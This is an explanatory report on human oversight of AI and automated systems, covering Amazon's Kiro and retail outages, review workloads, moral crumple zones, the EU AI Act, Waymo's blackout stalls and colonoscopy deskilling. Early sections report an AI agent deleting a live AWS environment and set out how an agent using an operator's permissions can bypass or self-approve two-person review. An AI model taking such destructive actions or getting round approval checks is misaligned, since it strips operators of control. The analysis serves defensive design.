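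Amazon replied that the cause was "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". An engineer was using a role with broader permissions than expected, and the company argued that the same thing could happen with any developer tool or without one. It described the event as brief and extremely limited, with no effect on computing, storage or databases and no customer inquiries. It also told the press that Kiro asks for authorisation before acting unless a user changes that setting.

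The two accounts conflict less than their tone suggests. In its reply, Amazon does not deny that Kiro deleted the environment. Excess permissions explain why Kiro could do so, but not why it tried to fix the problem by deleting the environment. Gizmodo points out that a person could have made the same mistake, but in this case an AI agent made it. Amazon also said it had no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools. Testing whether they are would require comparing the number of serious errors per change with and without AI, on work of similar difficulty.

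The Financial Times also reported an earlier outage involving Amazon's coding assistant Q Developer. A senior AWS employee told the newspaper that the outages were small but "entirely foreseeable", because engineers had let the agent resolve a problem without their intervention. Amazon said the claim that a second event had occurred at AWS was entirely false, and a spokesperson later told GeekWire that the event had happened elsewhere in Amazon.

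### How an agent gets past a two-person rule

Many companies require one person to make a change to a live system and another to approve it. AWS normally did too, according to the Financial Times, but the engineers in these incidents did not need a second person's approval. The newspaper also reported that AWS treated its AI tools as an extension of the operator and gave them the operator's permissions. Sharing permissions in this way can defeat the two-person rule in at least three ways.

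In the simplest case, the rule for changing a live system is only a custom. An experienced engineer may have direct access for emergencies, and everyone trusts that engineer to ask a colleague before deleting anything. An AI agent working through the same account has the same access but lacks the habit of asking first. The access control software checks only whether the account is allowed to delete things, so it lets the agent's request through.

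An agent can also approve its own changes if it proposes them under its own name and can use the account of an engineer who is entitled to approve them. The record then shows two names, although no person has looked at the change. Finally, a company may count the engineer who started the agent as the second person. If the agent asks "May I fix this?" and the engineer agrees without seeing that the fix includes a deletion, the engineer has agreed to a fix but has not reviewed the change.

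Published accounts do not establish which of these routes, if any, Kiro took, but the remedies are much the same for each. The agent should have its own account with fewer permissions than its operator has, and whoever started it should not be able to approve its work. The software guarding the system should require separate approval for deletions and other steps that are hard to undo, whatever instructions the agent has. After the December incident, AWS introduced mandatory peer review for access to live systems. The Stack noted that Amazon did not specify who counts as a peer, or whether the review covers access for an agent. Without knowing whether it covers agents, outsiders can't tell whether the new rule would have stopped Kiro.

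### Amazon's retail outages and the disputed sign-off

In March 2026 a larger series of failures hit Amazon's shopping site, which a different part of the company runs. NDTV's *Amazon Announces 90-Day Code Safety Reset Amid AI-Related Outages* describes two of them, drawing on a Business Insider report about internal documents. On 2 March customers saw wrong delivery times at checkout, and Amazon lost about 120,000 orders. On 5 March it lost 6.3 million orders in an outage. Roytburg (2026), in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop*, reports that the outage lasted about six hours and that shoppers could not check out or see prices.

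The Financial Times reported that a briefing for a meeting about the outages described a "trend of incidents" and listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" among the factors. The newspaper, which had seen both versions, said someone removed the reference to AI before the meeting. It also reported a new rule that junior and mid-level engineers would need a senior engineer to sign off any AI-assisted changes they made. The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code* and Wharton's *Governing AI Agents* both present the senior review as fact.

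In *‘Proceed with caution’* (Rogelberg, 2026), Amazon denies that junior and mid-level engineers need senior sign-off for AI-assisted changes. In a public correction, the company added that only one of the incidents involved AI tools and that none involved AI-written code. In that one incident, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki.

Amazon did apparently tighten its reviews in another way. The internal documents describe a 90-day "code safety reset" that requires two reviewers and formal documentation for every change to about 335 systems that directly affect customers. The denial and the documents can both be accurate if the reset applies to all changes in those systems, whether a person or an AI wrote them. Canadian Occupational Safety's *Amazon imposes 90 day ‘code safety reset’ after outages* reports both and does not treat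 them as contradictory. The evidence supports the two-reviewer rule fairly well, but the AI-specific rule remains in dispute.

Both rules would have had gaps. In the wiki case a person made the change, so a check on AI-written code would not have covered it. A reviewer would have caught the mistake only if they knew the wiki was out of date. The outage of 5 March came from a change that someone released without going through the formal documentation and approval process, and adding a second approver changes little if the software lets people skip approval.

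### Whether sign-off can keep up

Sign-off also takes time that senior engineers may not have. Suppose a team has 10 senior engineers and 30 junior and mid-level ones, who each make five changes a week. If a careful review takes 20 minutes, the 150 changes take 50 hours a week to review, or a manageable five hours for each senior engineer.

If AI triples the number of changes to 450 a week, careful review takes 150 hours, or 15 hours for each senior engineer. If each can spare only ten, the team has 100 hours, enough for 300 changes. The other 150 wait, and after four weeks the queue holds 600, which would take two weeks to review. The team could instead review everything in the time it has, at 13 minutes per change. Or it could have two people each spend 45 minutes on every change in the riskiest tenth. That takes 67.5 hours and leaves enough time to spot-check 97 of the remaining 405.

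This comparison of the plans assumes that nine of the 450 changes contain a serious fault, six of them in the riskiest tenth. It also assumes that a reviewer catches 60% of faults in a careful review and 40% in a hurried one. Two careful reviewers working independently would then catch 84%, since both would miss a fault only 16% of the time.

| Plan for one week | Changes left waiting | Serious faults caught | Serious faults released |
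|---|---|---|---|
| Careful review of as many as possible | 150 | 3.6 | 2.4 |
| Hurried review of everything | 0 | 3.6 | 5.4 |
| Two reviewers for the riskiest tenth, spot checks for the rest | 0 | 5.5 | 3.5 |

Carefully reviewing as many changes as possible releases the fewest faults, but only because a third of the work is never released. As the queue grew, people would be under more pressure to bypass the process. Concentrating on risky changes looks like the best compromise, provided the team can recognise them. If the 10% of changes it picks are no riskier than the rest, the plan catches only 1.9 faults and releases 7.1, which is worse than hurrying. The 84% figure also depends on the two reviewers judging independently. If both start from the same AI-written summary, they may well miss the same fault.

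Amazon's reset resembles the third plan, but it selects the systems where a fault would do the most damage rather than the changes most likely to contain one. The potential damage is easier to judge in advance. A company can also limit the damage from faults that reviewers miss, for example by releasing each change to a small share of customers first. Amazon's explanation of the wiki incident supports this approach, since the company admitted that its systems had let an engineer's error spread further than it should have.

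Reviewers also need protection from targets that reward speed, because a senior engineer whose manager counts releases has a reason to approve the next change quickly. AWS had reportedly set a goal for 80% of its developers to use AI for coding every week. In an October 2026 memo, *An update from Amazon engineering leadership on the role of the developer*, Terkowitz (2026) told Amazon's engineers that measures such as AI usage and the number of code changes were deeply flawed and could do harm as targets. Terkowitz also wrote that these measures were well correlated with the results that matter, so managers will probably keep watching them.

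Staffing cuts further reduce the available hours. After Amazon cut 16,000 corporate jobs in January 2026, several engineers told the Financial Times that the cuts had left them dealing with more urgent incidents each day, according to Techzine's *Amazon calls engineers together after AI-related outages*. Amazon disputes that the cuts caused the rise in disruptions.

### The moral crumple zone

When a system fails despite these checks, people often blame the last person who touched it. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish named this pattern in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. She argues that the human nearest to an automated system can absorb the blame in a similar way, even if that person had little control over what happened, and that this protects the technology and the company behind it. In one of her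 cases, the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, official accounts stressed the operators' mistakes, though a misleading indicator light had suggested that an open valve was closed.

Amazon's phrase "user error" partly fits Elish's idea. It directs attention to an engineer, although an organisation decides what permissions its engineers hold and whether an agent inherits them. But Amazon changed its procedures, and the published reports do not mention any punishment of the engineer. Elish's idea applies more fully when somebody goes to court.

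On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car driving itself struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Rafaela Vasquez, in the driver's seat, was employed to watch the road and take over if necessary. The US National Transportation Safety Board found in 2019 that the car's sensors had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software classified her at different times as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object. It discarded the record of her earlier movement each time the classification changed, so it failed to predict her path. Its designers had not accounted for pedestrians who cross away from a crosswalk.

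The software recognised an emergency 1.2 seconds before the car hit her. Uber had programmed it to wait one second before braking hard, to avoid reacting to false alarms. The car sounded its first warning about 0.2 seconds before impact. Uber had also disabled the car's factory-fitted emergency braking whenever its own software was driving.

The NTSB found that the probable cause was Vasquez's failure to watch the road because she was looking at her phone during the trip. It also found that Uber contributed by assessing safety risks poorly, overseeing its operators ineffectively, and lacking adequate measures against the complacency that sets in when automation works well. It attributed all of these to an inadequate safety culture. Some months before the crash, Uber had gone from two people in each car to one. A camera filmed the operators, but supervisors seldom checked the recordings, so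 they were unlikely to discover phone use.

In 2019 an Arizona prosecutor found no basis for charging Uber as a company. Vasquez was charged with negligent homicide in 2020, and in 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment and received three years' supervised probation. She was the only person prosecutors took to court, although she had the least say in how the car worked. She made one of the decisions that led to the crash, and people at Uber made the others when they chose the delay, disabled the brakes, assigned a single operator and left the recordings unwatched.

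### The case for holding individuals responsible

Vasquez could, however, brake or steer at any time, and the NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had enough time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. Uber's rules forbade using a phone while driving. A court can hardly tell a victim's family that the person in the driver's seat had no duty to watch the road. Penalties may also deter carelessness in people who have some control, and imposing one acknowledges a wrong in a way that adopting a new company procedure does not.

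Blaming only "the system" is also dangerous. If forty people each contributed a little to a failure, each can blame the other thirty-nine. Naming an owner for every decision, as in the table above, is partly a defence against this. But it is unfair to hold owners to account without giving them what the decision requires. An engineer who has 13 minutes for each review should not answer for missing a fault that takes an hour to find, though the manager who set that limit perhaps should.

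Individual responsibility can therefore extend to senior managers. UK financial regulation requires firms to assign responsibilities to named senior managers. If something goes wrong, regulators can penalise the responsible manager for not taking reasonable steps to prevent it. Under an equivalent rule, regulators in the Tempe case would have asked who approved the move to one operator and on what evidence. Given what Bainbridge reported about vigilance, a company that employs someone mainly to watch should expect lapses and plan for them.

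Blame also hinders learning, because people who fear punishment hide what they know. Some organisations hold blameless reviews after incidents to avoid this, though such a review does not prevent a prosecution for recklessness.

### What European law requires

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, gives organisations duties that would make it harder for them to leave everything to the person at the screen. Three of its articles matter most here.

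Article 4 covers staff competence for AI systems in general. It originally required providers and deployers to do their best to ensure a sufficient level of "AI literacy", meaning the skills and knowledge to use AI sensibly. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) weakened this duty, so providers and deployers must now take measures to support their staff's AI literacy but need not guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. The law firm Cooley emphasises the new role of the European Commission and member states in helping organisations, though organisations still have a duty of their own under the text.

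Articles 14 and 26 apply only to AI that the Act classes as high-risk. Article 14 is mainly for providers, who must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. This includes being able to understand its limits, notice anomalies, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it safely. Overseers must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept automated output and overlook signs that it is wrong. For systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical traits, Article 14 generally requires two competent people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it.

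Article 26 requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Deployers must also monitor the system and suspend its use if they have reason to think it presents a serious risk. As written, these duties come close to the table of decision rights, though the article does not specify how much time an overseer should have for each case.

The 2026 amendments postponed the duties on high-risk systems, mainly because the technical standards that companies need to show compliance were late.

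| Duty | Who has it | When it applies |
|---|---|---|
| Support staff's AI literacy (Article 4) | Providers and deployers | Now |
| Make effective oversight possible (Article 14) | Providers of high-risk AI | 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring and education; 2 August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products, such as medical devices |
| Assign competent overseers with authority (Article 26) | Deployers of high-risk AI | The same dates |

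In December 2026, only the literacy duty applies, in its weaker form. Systems already in use before the later dates are exempt from the high-risk rules until their design changes significantly. However, providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design has not changed. A hospital's AI system for reading scans could therefore stay outside the rules for some years if its provider does not significantly change the design, unless it was made for public hospitals.

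The high-risk rules would probably not cover the incidents in this section even if they had happened in Europe after those dates. Agents that repair a cost-reporting tool or advise engineers on an online shop are unlikely to count as high-risk. Cars come under separate vehicle legislation, and the Act's oversight article does not apply to them directly. An organisation with a similar problem would have to assign these decisions on its own initiative.

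### Whether oversight rules can make things worse

Ben Green, a scholar of technology and public policy, argues in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) that such policies can do harm. Green compared 41 policies that prescribe human oversight of government algorithms with research on how people use algorithmic advice. People often defer to bad advice, and when they override advice, they frequently do so in the wrong cases. Explanations of the algorithm's reasoning do not reliably help. If people cannot do what a policy asks, the policy protects nobody and makes a faulty system appear to be under control. An agency can then adopt an algorithm it would otherwise have had trouble defending and blame the overseer when something goes wrong, so the law itself turns the overseer into a moral crumple zone.

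Green proposes reversing the burden of proof. Before using an algorithm for a decision, an agency would have to justify using one at all and show evidence that the planned oversight works. The public could then review the proposal and reject it.

Article 14 of the AI Act requires effective oversight, not just a person's presence, so a provider whose system nobody can oversee should fail the compliance assessment. But providers of most high-risk systems outside regulated products assess their own compliance, and they have little reason to look hard for evidence that their overseers are ineffective.

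Others accept much of Green's diagnosis and propose ways to make oversight work. In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024), Sarah Sterz and colleagues argue that an effective overseer needs the power to affect the outcome, access to the relevant information, control over their own actions, and intentions that fit the role. The legal scholar Johann Laux wants institutions to assume that some overseers will be incompetent or have the wrong incentives, and to check their work. These proposals are compatible with Green's demand for evidence, since somebody still has to find out whether the conditions hold. Another reply to Green is that imperfect oversight may catch some errors that would otherwise go through. That is true, but it only helps if the organisation does not use the overseer to justify deploying a riskier system.

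Green's objection is strongest where the overseer has almost no time, or must stay alert through long periods in which nothing happens, as Vasquez had to. It is weaker for an engineer who has an hour to examine one change and the authority to refuse it. A deployer can test its own overseers by slipping known errors into their work and counting how many they catch, with precautions so that none reaches a customer or patient. If they catch two in twenty, the deployer should not rely on them as a safeguard or hold them responsible for the errors they miss.

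## Staffing human help for a surge in requests

A driverless taxi waiting at a junction needs an answer within seconds, and every other taxi in the district may need one at the same time. Robotaxi companies rely on remote assistance, in which a person elsewhere advises an automated vehicle on request without steering it directly. At Waymo, the car's software sends a question when the situation is ambiguous. The next available assistant looks at the scene and suggests an answer, which the software accepts or rejects. The assistant then moves on to another car.

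Waymo has about 70 assistants on duty worldwide at any time for its fleet of 3,000 cars, or one for every 43 cars, according to its *Advice, not control* (2026). The figures date from 17 February 2026, so they may not match staffing two months earlier, when a blackout in San Francisco left many of the company's cars waiting for help at once.

### Why average demand misleads

On an ordinary day, one person for 43 cars may be plenty. Waymo's head of operations, Ryan McNamara, wrote in a letter to Senator Edward Markey that a typical exchange lasts seconds and that the software resolves most requests itself before anyone answers. The company decides how many assistants it needs by tracking requests by city and time of day and projecting trips and mileage. Such projections work well when cars run into trouble independently. A double-parked lorry in Phoenix doesn't make one in Los Angeles more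 likely, so busy and quiet moments largely cancel out across a large fleet.

In a blackout, requests for help are no longer independent. In *Large-Area Emergency Lockdowns with Automated Driving Systems*, Goodall (2024) estimated the staff needed if every car in the United States drove itself, needed help once every 397 hours and occupied an assistant for five minutes each time. The estimate uses the Erlang C formula, which call centres use to calculate the chance that a caller has to wait, given the number of staff and the average workload. About 19,000 people working in shifts could support the whole country. But Boston alone has about 147,000 cars on the road at any moment, and if all of them needed help at once, they would outnumber the national workforce by nearly eight to one.

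The rate of one request in 397 hours comes from Waymo's driving in California in 2018 and is out of date. Better software makes the problem worse, though, because the company employs fewer assistants if cars need help less often, while an event the software can't handle still stops just as many cars.

Requests that arrive together need more staff than the same number spread out. In *Beyond Safety Drivers*, Daw, Hampshire and Pender (2019) modelled a remote centre that receives tasks in large batches. In their model, each batch comes from a single car, whose software simulates several possible futures and sends each to a different person, but a city-wide event has a similar effect. Sixty one-minute requests spread evenly over each minute keep 60 people busy. If 600 arrive together every ten minutes, the average is the same, but 70 people would take about nine minutes to answer them all. Daw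 and colleagues still found remote centres far more efficient than a safety driver in every car, so sharing assistants makes sense if the company also plans for surges.

A disruption can also cut the connection that remote help depends on. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith pointed out that if the San Francisco blackout had taken down all wireless communication, the cars could have received no remote help. The connection apparently held, since Waymo describes replies that came late. McNamara wrote that a car that loses contact can keep driving until it finds a place to pull over. However, *Remote Back Seat Operators*, from the office of Senator Edward J. Markey, notes that this assumes the car can leave the road without advice. In stationary traffic, it may have nowhere to pull over.

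### The blackout of 20 December 2025

On the Saturday before Christmas, a fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. The main outage began at 1:09 p.m. and peaked two hours later, according to Smart Cities Dive. Many traffic lights went dark. Waymo programs its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but in some cases the cars also sent a request to a human assistant to confirm that it was safe to cross, and waited for the answer.

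At first this mostly worked. Waymo (2026) reported no notable problems at dark traffic signals in the first hours, in a filing to California's Public Utilities Commission. However, firefighters had to move one of its cars near the burning substation at about 2:20 p.m., according to *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026). At about 3 p.m. the company began calling cars back because the power had failed at its own facilities. At 4 p.m. it told the San Francisco Chronicle that it was still serving the city, according to Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* (2026). Around 5 p.m. confirmation requests rose well above normal. Replies slowed, cars stood at junctions, and the traffic around them got worse. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m.

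The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*, a statement from the following week. According to the later filing, 829 cars were in the affected area at some point between noon and 11 p.m. and made 1,593 stops. California counts a stop if it lasts at least two minutes and the car cannot proceed without outside help. More than 96% of the stops ended with the car driving on by itself. In the other 60 or so, somebody had to come and move the car.

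Some accounts mistake the number of stops for the number of cars. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, wrote that over 1,500 robotaxis had stalled, but that is almost twice as many as were in the area. Cars stopped just under twice on average, though some may have stopped several times and others not at all. Waymo says that some stops had causes other than dark signals, such as congestion and erratic drivers, so dividing 1,593 by 7,000 does not give a failure rate for dark signals.

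The 96% figure also doesn't show how long the stops lasted, so a car that held up a junction for half an hour and then drove away counts as a success. At a city hearing in March 2026, Waymo's representatives declined to say how long its cars had obstructed traffic.

### How a short surge makes a long queue

The filing does not give the number of requests, and all seven companies that Markey's office questioned refused to disclose how often their cars need help. The example below therefore uses invented numbers. Suppose a fleet normally sends 60 requests a minute and has 70 assistants, who each take one minute to answer a request. Together they can answer 70 requests a minute, 10 more than the fleet normally sends.

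If a disruption raises requests to 90 a minute and staff can handle only 70, the queue grows by 20 a minute. After seven minutes, 140 cars are waiting, and the next one to join waits two minutes, long enough to count as a stop in California. After half an hour, 600 cars are waiting, and the wait is about 8.6 minutes.

If requests then fall to 60 a minute, the assistants can clear only ten waiting requests a minute on top of the new ones, so they need an hour to catch up. Of the 6,300 requests that arrive from the start of the surge until the queue clears, 3,600 come after the surge ends. San Francisco's experience is consistent with a queue that outlasts the surge. According to SFMTA, reports of stranded robotaxis peaked between 6 and 8 p.m., after Waymo had suspended its service. But people may report problems late, and some cars were still on their way to depots.

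Waymo's published figures also suggest that a shortage of assistants was only part of the problem. Even if all 7,000 crossings had happened before the suspension and each had produced a request, that would be about 25 requests a minute over nearly five hours. Seventy assistants could handle that rate if each request took a minute. If each answer took only ten seconds, they could have replied to all 829 cars in about two minutes. Either the requests were heavily bunched, or they took much longer than usual, or the same cars sent repeated requests. The assistants were also serving Waymo's other cities, and each may answer only the types of request they have trained for.

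Smith suggested poor sorting and assignment of requests as another possible cause, since it can make delays longer than a staff shortage alone would. Pictures from that evening showed robotaxis blocking other robotaxis, so advising a blocked car would not have helped until the car in its way had moved. Waymo has not published enough to decide between these explanations.

The example leaves out some of the ways that waiting cars affect the number of requests. A waiting car cannot reach the next dark signal and send another request, so the queue grows more slowly. But a stopped car can also trap others that would otherwise have needed no help.

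### Comparing the remedies

The table applies several remedies to the same half-hour surge, one at a time.

| Remedy | Most cars waiting | Longest wait | Time to clear the queue |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 600 | 8.6 minutes | 60 minutes |
| Avoid one request in ten during the surge | 330 | 4.7 minutes | 33 minutes |
| Cut each answer from 60 to 54 seconds | 367 | 4.7 minutes | 21 minutes |
| Answer the most urgent tenth first | 600 | Almost none for urgent requests, 9.4 minutes for others | 60 minutes |
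| Add 20 reserve assistants after 20 minutes | 400 | 4.4 minutes | 13 minutes |
| Take a quarter of the cars off the road beforehand | Almost none | Almost none | None needed |
| Suspend service after 10 minutes, if requests fall at once | 200 | 2.9 minutes | 20 minutes |

Waymo has concentrated on avoiding requests, which is attractive because it needs no extra people. Chinmay Jain, a product director at the company, told the March hearing that Waymo can now inform the whole fleet of a regional outage, so that cars need not contact an assistant at dark traffic lights (Wang, 2026, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*). The change also removes a human check that Waymo once thought prudent. Whether that is wise depends on how often assistants refused a crossing, which Waymo has not published. The check added delay and little safety if they approved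 nearly every crossing, but if they stopped one car in fifty from pulling out in front of a bus, removing it reduces traffic jams at the risk of collisions.

Shorter answers help about as much, but assistants who hurry may give bad advice. It would be better to avoid repeating the same question. If eight cars are waiting at one junction, one person could assess it for all of them, provided the software treats the cars as a group. Smith doubted this would be easy in a system designed to handle each car separately.

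As at the support desk, triage reorders the queue without shortening it. Assistants should help a car that blocks an ambulance or ten other cars before one at the kerb, but they cannot tell which is which from a request that reads only "dark signal ahead". Waymo told the hearing that it had created a kind of triage system for operational problems.

Reserve staff are more useful the sooner they can start. Twenty extra people would prevent the queue if they started at the outset, but if they started 20 minutes later, 400 cars would already be waiting. Reserve staff also need current training, so a company can't simply reassign people from its accounts department. Waymo spreads its assistants over four centres in Arizona, Michigan and the Philippines, which protects it if one centre loses power. McNamara wrote that Waymo can deploy additional assistants when needed, but did not say how many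 or how quickly. Bilal Mahmood, the city supervisor who had called for the hearing, said Waymo needed to be able to bring in a much larger workforce in emergencies, according to The Voice of San Francisco.

Reducing the fleet works well in the example because requests fall with the number of cars. Taking just over two cars in nine off the road keeps requests below 70 a minute. In its own letter to Markey, Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, described a policy that links the number of cars to the help available. The company monitors how busy its assistants are and, if necessary, offers fewer robotaxis, calls in more staff or moves work to another centre. The letter includes no evidence of how well this has worked in a real surge.

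The figures for suspension understate how many cars will be waiting for help, because cars stay on the streets after a company stops accepting new passengers. Waymo let passengers finish their trips, and cars returning to a depot still had to cross dark junctions. If requests in the example stay at 90 a minute for 15 minutes after the decision, 500 cars are waiting by then instead of 200. A company that suspends its service therefore also needs to tell empty cars to park nearby, if there is space out of the traffic.

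### An outdated rule or a management failure

Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University who studies self-driving vehicle safety, called the blackout an "operational management failure". He told Fortune that the cars' software did not appear to have failed. In his view, the company could not deal with so many cars needing help at once and should have suspended service as soon as they started having trouble.

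Waymo focused more on its confirmation rule. It said that it had introduced the rule out of caution in its early days, that the rule had worked in smaller outages, and that it was now changing the rule to suit the size of its fleet.

These explanations fit together quite well. Under such a rule, the workload depends on the number of cars multiplied by the number of dark signals each one meets, so a company with 50 cars might never notice the problem. Managers have to check old rules as the fleet grows. A better rule for dark signals should help in another blackout, but Koopman's criticism applies equally to an earthquake, when the cars may need help for a reason no rule covers.

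The timing supports Koopman. Waymo suspended its service almost five hours after the main outage began and nearly an hour after requests surged. However, Waymo's representatives told the hearing that the utility's estimates of when power would return had been too optimistic. Each decision to carry on may have looked reasonable if Waymo expected power to return soon. Suspension also leaves passengers without a ride, and some of them had no trains that evening.

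An organisation can avoid making that guess under pressure by agreeing on a trigger beforehand. Waymo has since added an automatic alert for sudden increases in requests about dead signals. This should save time if someone on shift has the authority to shrink the fleet when the alert sounds. The company says it has a team of incident managers available day and night, but it has not said what level of demand requires them to act.

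Regulators could set some of these conditions. Koopman and the engineer Missy Cummings want companies to meet additional permit requirements once their fleets pass a certain size, according to a Reuters analysis in the Cyprus Mail. Cummings also wants the federal government to make sure companies have backup remote operations. San Francisco has asked California for emergency plans that grow with the fleet and that companies test in exercises with the city. Fleet size matters as well as the number of cars per assistant, because if a company doubles both its cars and its staff, the wait in the example remains 8.6 minutes but 1,200 cars are standing in the same streets.

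### Fireworks and floods

Waymo acted sooner on 25 December, five days after the blackout, when it paused its San Francisco service because of an official flash flood warning, as KTVU's *Waymo pauses San Francisco service amid severe weather* reported. But official warnings can come too late to trigger a pause. In Atlanta the following May, streets flooded before the authorities had issued an advisory, Waymo told The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo Atlanta operations paused after robotaxis got stuck in flash floods* (2026). One car needed recovery and a handful of others were delayed.

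The fireworks on 4 July 2026 brought crowds, traffic and unexpected road closures near the Golden Gate Bridge, which left about a dozen Waymo cars with nowhere to go. Some stood so long that their batteries ran out. Roadside crews and tow trucks had to remove cars, according to *Fourth Of July Gridlock Killed Waymo's High-Tech Self-Driving Cars* (Clark, 2026). KQED's *San Francisco Mayor Daniel Lurie Calls on State to Tighten Autonomous Vehicle* (2026) reports more than 30 cars stuck in the event's only parking area, so the two counts may cover different places or times.

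More remote assistants would have made little difference. An assistant can suggest a path only if one exists, and a car with a flat battery needs a tow truck. There were too few people on the street, and a company that had prepared only for a repeat of December would have hired more remote assistants instead.

Waymo told Gazetteer SF that unplanned closures had contributed to the congestion. The closures may have surprised the company, but the fireworks were scheduled, and it could have kept most of its cars away. Waymo also said its cars had successfully served other large events, including World Cup matches, which suggests that crowds alone don't always stop its cars from working.

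On 18 November 2026 a storm brought central San Francisco its heaviest rain for that date since 1918. Infobae's *Una tormenta histórica inundó San Francisco y dejó robotaxis de Waymo varados* (2026) reported that Waymo said it had followed the storm for hours and reduced its fleet before pausing service shortly after 11 a.m. At least five cars still got stuck on flooded streets, according to the mayor, and one passenger waited half an hour before remote staff moved her car into another lane. Five days later, with more storms and very high tides forecast, Waymo paused service at 4 a.m., before the worst weather arrived. Los Angeles Times' *Waymo pauses service ahead of San Francisco storms* (2026) reported that the company had been talking to the city for several days.

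Waymo has evidently become more willing to stop early when it has a forecast. The five stranded cars in November are hard to compare with the 60 or so retrievals in December, because the mayor gave five as a minimum, while the December figure comes from company records. Waymo has not said how many cars remained on the road in November or how many requests they sent. A smaller fleet probably meant fewer stranded cars, though lighter demand for rides in a storm might also have contributed.

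None of these events tested the new procedure for dark signals, and a substation fire or an earthquake comes without a forecast. Pausing also stops the service that resilience is meant to protect. This matters little while passengers can take a bus or call a human driver, but would be serious in a city where most people depended on robotaxis. A convincing test would be another unexpected blackout on a busy evening, or a realistic exercise, after which Waymo published the number of requests, waiting times and the number of cars on the road.

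## Training people, keeping their skills and rehearsing failure

Extra staff shorten a queue only if they can already do the job when they are called in. Radiologists who have to read scans unaided and clerks who take over from a chatbot must be just as ready. Training has to teach them how the AI fails and how to do the task without it, and give them practice in switching under pressure.

A hospital might use a tool that flags head scans with signs of bleeding and moves them to the top of the radiologists' list. Staff might need to know that it often misses small bleeds in patients who have had brain surgery, or that the flags stop if it loses its connection to the scanner. They also need to be able to sort the scans themselves, and to switch to doing so when the tool fails. At 3 a.m., that means noticing that the flags have stopped, finding the downtime procedure and starting it while 40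 scans wait. Someone can have one of these abilities without the others. Someone who reads scans very well may not know where the procedure is, and staff who have passed a course on the tool's weaknesses may not have sorted a scan in two years.

### The Polish colonoscopy study

The best-known evidence that professionals get worse at working without AI comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor passes a camera through the bowel. One aim is to find and remove adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. A common measure of performance is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma.

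*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) uses records from four Polish centres that introduced an AI tool at the end of 2021. The tool marks suspected growths on the screen while the doctor works. After it was introduced, it was on some days and off others. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the tool arrived with those done without AI in the three months after. They left out the first 100 examinations at each centre, when doctors were still getting used to the tool.

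The 19 doctors had an average of 27.6 years' experience, and each had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Before the AI was introduced, they found adenomas in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%). Afterwards, on days without it, they found them in 145 of 648 (22.4%). The fall was 6.0 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5, so the data are compatible with either a small or a very large decline. If the two groups of patients were comparable, the doctors missed adenomas in about one patient in 17 that they would have found a few months earlier.

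### Whether the AI caused the fall

The groups were not quite comparable. The later patients included more men, who tend to have more adenomas, but were also slightly younger, and younger people tend to have fewer. After adjusting for sex and for whether patients were over 60, Budzyń and colleagues still found that the odds of detection were 31% lower in the later group. They could not adjust for information missing from the records, which included the reason for the examination for more than a third of the patients.

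Workload is a more serious problem. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, pointed out in Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths* that the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382. Poland had suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, and the centres used the spare capacity to see more people from their waiting lists. Tired or hurried doctors may find fewer precancerous growths. The researchers did not have data on how long each doctor spent inspecting the bowel, which would have helped to settle whether this happened.

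Even on days with AI, doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, below the 28.4% they had found before they had the tool. A habit of relying on the AI could produce that result if the AI only partly offset the effect of the habit. But so could a busier schedule or a different mix of patients, which would have lowered detection on days with and without AI.

Detection also fell unevenly, from 37.5% to 22.4% among the five women in the group and from 25.2% to 22.4% among the 14 men. The women therefore account for roughly two thirds of the overall decline. There is no obvious reason why AI should affect women more, and with so few doctors, the result may depend heavily on a handful of them.

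*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) summarises another objection, that the number of adenomas per examination did not fall significantly. This objection is weaker than it sounds, because the number fell by about a fifth, from 0.54 to 0.43, which matches the drop in the detection rate and narrowly misses statistical significance. The number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, stayed level, though doctors found too few of them for a precise comparison.

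Osmani also doubted that someone with 27 years' experience could lose a skill in three months, and suggested that the doctors had changed their habits. The co-author Marcin Romańczyk has admitted that the team could not tell whether doctors saw less or carried out the examination differently, according to Centrum.cz's *Lékaři s AI přehlédli 22 % nádorových lézí*. A missed growth is equally bad for the patient in either case, but a reminder might restore a habit within a day, while a lost skill needs weeks of practice.

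In December 2025 the journal printed several letters about the study and a reply from the researchers, who described their work as a way of generating hypotheses and called for rigorous trials to test whether the effect is real. They also raised a possible problem with earlier trials, which had compared doctors using AI with doctors working without it. If the second group had already come to rely on AI, those trials would have exaggerated its benefit.

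### What later studies found

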